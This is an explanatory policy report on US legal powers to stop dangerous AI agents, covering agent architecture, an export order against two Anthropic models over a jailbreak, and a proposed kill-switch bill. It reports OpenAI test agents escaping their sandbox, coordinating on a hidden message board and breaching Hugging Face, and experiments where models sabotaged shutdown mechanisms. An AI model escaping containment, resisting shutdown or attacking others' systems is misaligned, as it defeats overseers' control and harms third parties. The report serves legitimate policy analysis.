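# Shutting down or preventing dangerous AI agents: legal powers, duties and their enforcement against open-source distribution

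## What does it mean to shut down an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent given an unpaid invoice can email a reminder and record the payment, whereas a chatbot would only write a reply. Companies use agents to write software, search it for security flaws and handle office work. An agent that makes a mistake or is given a harmful task may keep acting until someone stops it.

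The law can address that problem in two ways. A shutdown power is legal authority to order someone to stop, suspend or slow a model or an agent. A prevention duty requires a company to assess risks, add safeguards or withhold a release before any harm occurs. Obeying an order to stop requires shutdown capability, the technical ability to carry it out. A law may require this capability, which the press calls a kill switch. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, considers that phrase misleading because it makes a question of authority (who may stop what, and on what evidence) look like an engineering problem. He has a point, but the engineering comes first here because it determines who can obey an order.

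### The parts of an agent

Five parts of an agent matter for stopping it: the model weights, the harness, the computing hardware, the accounts and credentials, and the network connection. Different people or organizations often control them.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The provider controls the copies, so withdrawing the model cuts off every agent that calls it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Deleting the original file does not stop other copies from working.

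A model's weights do nothing by themselves. As Perez explains, a model instructed to send an email only produces a request, and a program with access to the mail account sends the email. The harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions, carries out most such requests. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task, normally controls the harness. Because the harness is conventional software, the usual ways of stopping software work on it, whatever the model writes.

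Stopping only the model is less reliable. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a model is like a replaceable actor and the harness is like the stage and the script. He said that if OpenAI cut off his connection, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a model on another company's cloud, and finally to a Chinese one. OpenClaw, a widely used harness, already does this automatically, treating a provider's cut-off as a fault to work around. According to its *Model failover* documentation page, OpenClaw stops using a revoked key for ten minutes at first. Meanwhile, it tries the operator's other accounts with the same provider and then the next model on a list the operator has configured. If the operator has picked a specific model for a session, OpenClaw returns an error message instead. The operator's cancel command stops all further attempts.

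Nguyen went further and argued that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a kill switch. A harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, often on several computers. His conclusion may be true of a harness that somebody has deliberately copied to many places and supplied with many accounts, but it is much too pessimistic for the ordinary case, a program on a known machine under a known person's name. He also argued that a model without its harness cannot be "rogue" at all. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 on the incident described at the end of this section partly supports this. It found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during a security test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its standing instructions. But OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some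 of the behaviour behind the incident, and whatever a model has learned in training stays in its weights when it is moved to another harness.

Whoever owns a machine or data centre can switch off that hardware. In a single building, stopping an agent "could be literally pulling a plug", Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today, but that also stops everything else in the building. A company that pulls the plug faces angry customers and possible liability, and Vermeer doubts that doing so would be rational unless the company is also liable for failing to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) pointed out that large systems run across many machines and have no single plug. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence, which would build a means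 of shutdown into the hardware. Nvidia launched a more modest product, Sentry, in September 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. Nvidia claims it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

Accounts and credentials (passwords and digital keys) let the agent use a mailbox, a bank account or a code repository. The service that provides each account can revoke access, and the operator usually can too. Each revocation removes one ability, but the agent keeps running with the others. Large agents also give credentials to sub-agents, so *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks credentials for a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company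 account.

The operator, the owner of the local network and the internet provider can each cut an agent's network connection. This halts an agent that calls a hosted model over the internet, because it loses access to the model, but an agent whose model weights are stored on the machine it runs on keeps working on whatever files and devices it can reach locally.

Stopping an agent may not stop everything it started. According to *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), the agent may already have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled a later action or launched a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent can also trigger a task set to run when the agent's regular signal stops, so someone has to disable any such task before stopping the agent.

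Telling the agent to stop is the weakest method. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. Those situations were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance to shutdown was roughly 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour tested. Agents can also stop when they should not. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's told it to. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter. Shutdown therefore depends on the five parts and the people who hold them.

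### The same agent on a hosted model and on open weights

For example, a small mail-order firm might use an agent to collect debts. The agent can send mail from the firm's mailbox and issue demands through a payment service. Because of an error, it starts billing people who owe nothing. In the hosted version, the harness runs on an office computer and calls a commercial model over the internet. In the local version, the firm has downloaded an open-weight model and runs both the model and the harness on the office computer.

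| Who could act | Hosted version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, as operator | Can close the harness | Can close the harness |
| The company behind the model | Can cut off the firm's account or withdraw the model | Has no means of stopping it |
| The website that offers the weights | Plays no part | Can prevent new downloads, but not this use |
| A cloud provider | Can act if the model or the harness runs on its machines | Can act only if the firm moves the agent to a rented machine |
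| The mail and payment services | Can each close an account | Can each close an account |
| The internet provider | Can halt the agent by cutting the line | Can isolate the agent, which keeps running |

The company behind a hosted model receives every request, so it may notice a dangerous agent and can cut off its access to the model. Companies also use this control for ordinary business reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that on 4 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw. Anyone who wanted to continue had to pay by use.

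In the local version, the developer has no connection to the agent and probably does not know that it exists. Two companies can still stop this agent's harm by blocking its emails and payment demands. An agent that attacks other computers directly needs neither an email nor a payment account, so stopping it would fall to the internet provider, which could disconnect it, or to officials with the right to enter the office and switch off the machine. If the operator puts a downloaded model at the end of the harness's fallback list, the agent will switch from the hosted version to the local one as soon as the model provider cuts off access.

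### Whom a law can address, and when

Legislators have five main addressees to choose from:

- the developer, who trains a model or substantially modifies one;
- the publisher, who puts weights or agent software online for others to download;
- the hosting platform, which stores those files and serves the downloads;
- the cloud provider, which rents out computing hardware;
- the operator, whom the European Union's AI Act calls the "deployer".

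One person can fill several of these roles. Somebody who downloads a model, retrains it, uploads the result and runs an agent on it is its developer, publisher and operator. In a business, the more common difficulty is that two parties share a role. When a vendor builds an agent into office software, either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might be the one to stop it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* leaves open which of them it would be.

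What the law can do depends as much on when it acts as on whom it addresses. Before release, it can make the developer test a model, add safeguards or hold it back. Once open weights are released, the developer no longer controls the copies. During operation, an authority can order a stop, but only someone who controls one of the five parts can carry it out. After harm, courts and agencies can investigate, fine, award damages or prosecute, and the developer's or operator's legal exposure is the same whether or not the agent can still be recalled. For example, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

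AI systems seem to be stopped only rarely while in operation. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the usual problem in cases of fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring was that no one had clear legal authority. In cases involving physical harm or agents, the technical means were mostly missing. Machine coding yields rough percentages at best, but the difference suggests that a new legal power would not by itself stop many agents.

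### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The event that put shutdown laws on the political agenda involved agents that their own developer was testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website is a main distribution point for open models. OpenAI's report and its shorter companion, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

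- Late May: an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- 5 July: after an outage, OpenAI took the affected server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.
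- 11 to 13 July: agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an intrusion.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer concerned about its own data.
- 19 July: an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside the company's own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI linked that activity to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began containment.
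- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, all supposedly working in isolation, used the message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The three spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research. The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators looked almost only at 7 to 13 July and were not asked to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or response, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary. The record of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure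 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to its August account, however, the internal alert came six days after the intrusion had peaked, and staff recognised the connection only the following day, partly by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had by then stopped the attack on its side by closing the entry points, rebuilding machines and revoking credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company could not tell whether the agents ran on a hosted or an open-weight model. Its own analysts had first tried hosted models, but safeguards blocked the attack data, so they ran an open-weight model on the company's own hardware. For about a week, no authority could have sent a shutdown order to the right company, because Hugging Face did not know who operated the agents and the operator did not know that there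 was anything to stop.

Switching off these agents took OpenAI days, even though it controlled nearly every part of them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended programs the agents had started, closed the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The same day, they blocked the evaluation and, at first, all outgoing network traffic from the research environment. By 23 July they had reported the model family shut down and its weights locked away, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. According to Axios, OpenAI now requires responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

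On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

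## Can the US government already order an AI model offline?

The US Commerce Department took two AI models offline with a letter about six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. The department relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. No court has decided whether that law gives it this power. The government has other powers for emergencies, but Congress wrote none of them for AI models, and most depend on a foreign connection or a threat of war.

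### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

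On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which is a letter telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

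The department's order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the department had not told it to cut off. Its other models stayed available. A company that already verified its customers' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans, so the worldwide shutdown resulted partly from how Anthropic signs up its users.

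The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had often sent is-informed letters before, but none had covered every foreigner, wherever they lived. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS usually tells an American chip company privately that it needs a licence to supply particular Chinese customers, and a broader public restriction often follows. A letter takes effect at once because BIS does not have to publish a proposal and wait for comments.

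Other departments did not have to agree to the letter either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

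The order also affected many people the government had no reason to fear. More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, protested that it took tools away from defenders, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, pointed out in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that allied governments using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems lost it too.

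### What had the jailbreak shown?

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a jailbreak of Fable 5 could produce something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

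Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described a much smaller problem. The company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It understood that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government recalled models for findings like that.

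Anthropic's later account was more detailed and slightly less dismissive. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If those results are right, attackers could get from other models anything the order denied them. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, released a coding version under a permissive licence in the week of the ban, as Krikorian pointed out, and a letter to Anthropic has no effect on that model.

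Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Krikorian complained that the government had published no threshold or technical finding by which anyone could judge the order, and no means of contesting it. He also thought that Sacks and Anthropic could not both be telling the truth. They could both be truthful at least about the refusal, since a company that considered a finding trivial might well decline to withdraw its best model over it. Without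 the government's evaluation, it is harder to resolve their disagreement about how dangerous the finding was.

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with some of its trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

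In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is awkward for the government if it based the order on CAISI's assessment, but the public has only Anthropic's account of the finding.

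Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- early access for official evaluators to its most capable new models and their safeguards, before broad release;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic made these commitments in the announcement that its models were coming back, though it did not describe them as conditions for lifting the order, and some of them continued work already under way.

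The letter also made it risky for other developers to decline a voluntary procedure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. No statute required OpenAI to agree. An executive order of 2 June had set out only a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not.

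### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

The Commerce Department cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

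The order is lawful only if the risk matches those provisions, the rules control the model, and a foreigner's use of the model counts as an export.

The risk is a poor match for the second provision, the military-intelligence rule, which concerns listed countries, whereas the letter also barred Canadians and Britons. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also observes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic on the facts. It finds a basis in the public record for concern about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do to computer systems, but it knows of no earlier case in which BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement over that concern.

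The first provision has no list of countries, but it may require the department to follow a set procedure. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties, including Lieu, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed an interagency and public-notice process. They read section 4817(b)(2)(B) as requiring that process before the department classifies something as an emerging technology. Kessler later said that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but that answer was about letters in general and does not settle whether this statute requires more.

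The model also has to count as controlled "technology", which the rules define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights are the part most likely to qualify. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of advanced models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, which Mayer Brown considers a first. It did not identify any item whose development, production or use required them.

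The hardest part is establishing an export, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models and customers never receive the weights. For customers inside the United States, the department relied on the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.13, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who shows secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California has exported them to China. Whether the rule covers Fable 5 depends on whether Anthropic "releases" the model to a foreign person by letting that person query it.

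The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it does not. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to technology is not necessarily a release, because neither necessarily reveals how the technology works. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on widely and which were still on BIS's website in June.

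The essay then considers the government's best reply, which is that access to a model gradually gives away the technology through distillation. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. Computers run object code, a translation of the source code that programmers write, and a skilled engineer can work backwards from it with great effort. The deemed-export rule excludes object code anyway, so it would be odd to treat the difficult extraction of a model differently.

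Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more willing to find legal authority for the order. He divided what it might control into weights, outputs and access. The weights fit the rules most clearly, but controlling them would affect only foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including researchers needed to fix the flaw. Outputs are more promising for the government. If the rules control equipment and software used in cyberattacks, then an answer containing the information necessary to build or use them may itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic releases its answers to users. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, so the legal question would depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

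Suppose a Canadian web designer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair a page layout. The weights never leave the server, and the answer contains nothing that export law controls. The government could block her only under the broadest theory, that access is itself an export. If she asked for working attack code and got it, Rozenshtein's output theory might apply. If she worked for Anthropic in San Francisco and could copy the weights, the deemed-export rule would probably apply in the ordinary way.

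Rozenshtein wrote a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, which had the text, argues in response that Lutnick restricted two named models and did not mention their outputs. It adds that an answer that does not yet exist is only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Given the letter's wording, the essay's argument is stronger. But the two disagree less than their titles suggest, since Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. His theory would best support a narrower order requiring Anthropic to withhold particular kinds of answer from foreign users.

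### Why no court or legislature has settled the question

One customer, Legion LegalTech, did challenge the order. The company has employees in Canada and had built its litigation software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, asking the judge to cancel the order and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, signalling that it would seek an injunction. It argued that the government had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency statute discussed below, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later, the department lifted the controls. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on its arguments.

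The next dispute may end the same way. A company that can no longer offer its best hosted model has a strong reason to negotiate, and 18 days is a short time in federal litigation. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger must show that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

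Courts sometimes accept the constitutional argument. In February and March 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on 27 August, holding that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". The case concerned government business and took no model offline, but it is relevant because some observers suspected that the June letter was also punishment. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

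Congress could remove the doubt about remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over a network, as it already regulates exports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The firm explained that BIS did not then consider cloud computing an export. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the authority for the June order, because the House is unlikely to have voted for a power it thought BIS already had.

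The bill has not become law. The *Remote Access Security Act* page on Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, listed the Senate's receipt of the bill on 13 January as the last step. Senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

A narrower measure may pass first. Eastland reported in early December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. Part of the act aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Renting a chip to train a model is different from asking someone else's model a question, so the provision would not change the argument about Fable 5.

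### Other emergency powers and court orders

If the government doubted its export-control powers, it could turn to several other existing powers, listed in this table. Bills that would create a dedicated power come later in the report.

| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A BIS finding of unacceptable risk | The company that receives it | The same day |
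| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A presidential declaration of emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | People and companies under US jurisdiction, in dealings that involve a foreign interest | Immediately, once the president has declared the emergency and issued an order |
| 2019 order on technology supply chains | A Commerce Department finding that technology from a foreign adversary poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Parties to US transactions in that technology | After a review by the department |
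| Defense Production Act, Title I | A presidential finding that the measure promotes national defence | Companies that receive a priority order or an allocation | As soon as the government issues the order |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A presidential proclamation: war or the threat of war for wire networks, any national emergency for radio | Operators of communications facilities | Immediately after the proclamation |
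| Court injunction | A lawsuit with a valid legal claim and a threat of irreparable harm | The defendant, and people who knowingly act together with it | From hours for a temporary order to weeks or months for a longer one |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, avoids the problem of defining an export because it covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury already uses it to forbid certain cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials", an exception meant to protect the free exchange of works such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The government could respond that the exception protects material that already exists, whereas Fable 5 writes each answer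 on request. No court has ruled on this question for an AI model. (The export rules have their own exception for published material, which matters most for open weights.) The act also would not cover an American's purely domestic use of an American model, so it could lead to a complete shutdown only if a company was again unable to separate its users.

The 2019 order, Executive Order 13873, rests on the same act. President Trump issued it to keep foreign adversaries from exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the order was designed for imports and directs officials to identify the adversary. It might cover a hosted model that a Chinese company sells to American businesses, but it would not cover Fable 5, which an American company developed.

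The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is better suited to making companies do things than to making them stop. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, an official could allocate a data centre's computing power to defence work, leaving none for a dangerous model. That would be a strained use of the act, which allows controls on the civilian market only for scarce materials that are essential to defence. A separate part of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the most powerful models to report on safety tests, a requirement that President Trump ended in January 2025. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

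Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, comes closest to Nguyen's idea of shutting down the internet. The president may close wire communication facilities or take control of them during a war or threat of war, and the government must compensate the owners. For radio stations and other devices that emit radio waves, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. Congress wrote these provisions long before the internet, and it is uncertain whether a data centre that runs a model counts as a facility for wire communication. Even if it does, the president would cut off hospitals, banks and everyone else on the same lines, and agents that run on local weights would keep running.

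An injunction is far more precise than the emergency powers. It needs no foreign connection, proclamation or national-security finding, so it can reach an American who runs an agent for domestic purposes. None of the emergency powers is well suited to stopping the mail-order firm whose agent bills people who owe nothing, but a state attorney general or a customer with a valid claim could ask a judge to order the firm to stop. The order would bind the firm whether its agent used a hosted model or downloaded weights. Victims of hacking can also seek injunctions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers.

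Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge grant a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the defendant agrees. A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, but it requires notice to the defendant and usually a hearing. Both orders bind the defendant, its staff and others who knowingly act with it. A cloud provider that only rents out the machine running the AI may fall outside that group, so the plaintiff might have to sue it as well. The plaintiff also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward on 20 July 2026.

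## What would the proposed US shutdown laws add?

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) an express shutdown power, with a defined trigger, a right of appeal and daily fines. It would also require large AI companies to have the technical means to obey a shutdown order. Some other bills would require those means but let the companies decide whether to use them. Others would only set out how organisations should keep track of their agents. Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026.

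Lieu's office has published a draft, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. He and Moran introduced the bill ten days later as H.R. 9917. The draft's main thresholds, deadlines and penalties match those in PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a legislation tracker's summary of H.R. 9917, but other wording may have changed. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had not yet disclosed the break-in at the time. Lieu later presented the bill as an answer to that incident, but the drafters had not written it with the incident in mind.

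### Which companies would the AI Kill Switch Act cover?

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Its definition of a system includes software that acts autonomously by means of AI, so it includes agents. A company would have duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it runs such a system, or runs another system that incorporates it;
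- it offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts companies that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A publisher that only puts weights online for download would probably not meet the second condition.

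The revenue condition works badly for new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had earned nothing in 2025. The draft does not specify whether each model counts as a separate system. If each one does, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 in the weeks when the Commerce Department considered it dangerous. If all the Claude models count as one system, earlier sales would bring Anthropic under the bill. On either reading, a start-up with a dangerous first model would be outside the bill until at least the following January.

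DHS could close some of these gaps when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would consider the burden on small businesses, the national-security importance of a company's work and how a developer makes its weights available.

Several companies may also have duties for the same model. A cloud provider that sells access to another developer's model would have its own duties if it earned enough from those sales, so DHS might need to send several orders to take one model offline.

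Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending single accounts would be the most useful power in everyday cases, because it covers customers who may break the law or the terms of service. For example, the model provider could cut off a mail-order firm whose agent bills people who owe nothing, without affecting other customers. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The company would carry out any order itself. DHS would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

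### What would justify an order?

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The draft lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
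- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The draft's examples of loss of control include a system changing its safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. All four kinds exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

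Only the second kind of incident requires any damage, so DHS could sometimes act before damage occurred, such as when a model tampered with its monitoring. The threshold may be too low. A coding agent that edits a settings file to skip a permission check has altered its operational rules without authorisation, even if the file belongs to a hobby website. The company would have 15 days to report it, and DHS would have grounds for a proportionate order.

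The bill is much weaker against a dangerous model that does what people ask. Suppose a company discovers that its model gives customers accurate instructions for making a pathogen. If the model has not hidden anything, disobeyed anyone or hurt anyone so far, it is hard to see which of the bill's kinds of incident has occurred. The draft does not let DHS issue an order because of a credible risk of catastrophe. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk", according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), but the draft uses that phrase only in describing the graduated controls that DHS might require companies to build.

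The same press release claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June export order and the Hugging Face incident. The bill almost certainly would not cover the June case, in which Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to find software flaws and it did. The model did not resist or conceal anything, and the researchers were arguably red-teaming. DHS could not have used the bill to order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so a government with the same worry would probably use export law again, which the draft would not prevent.

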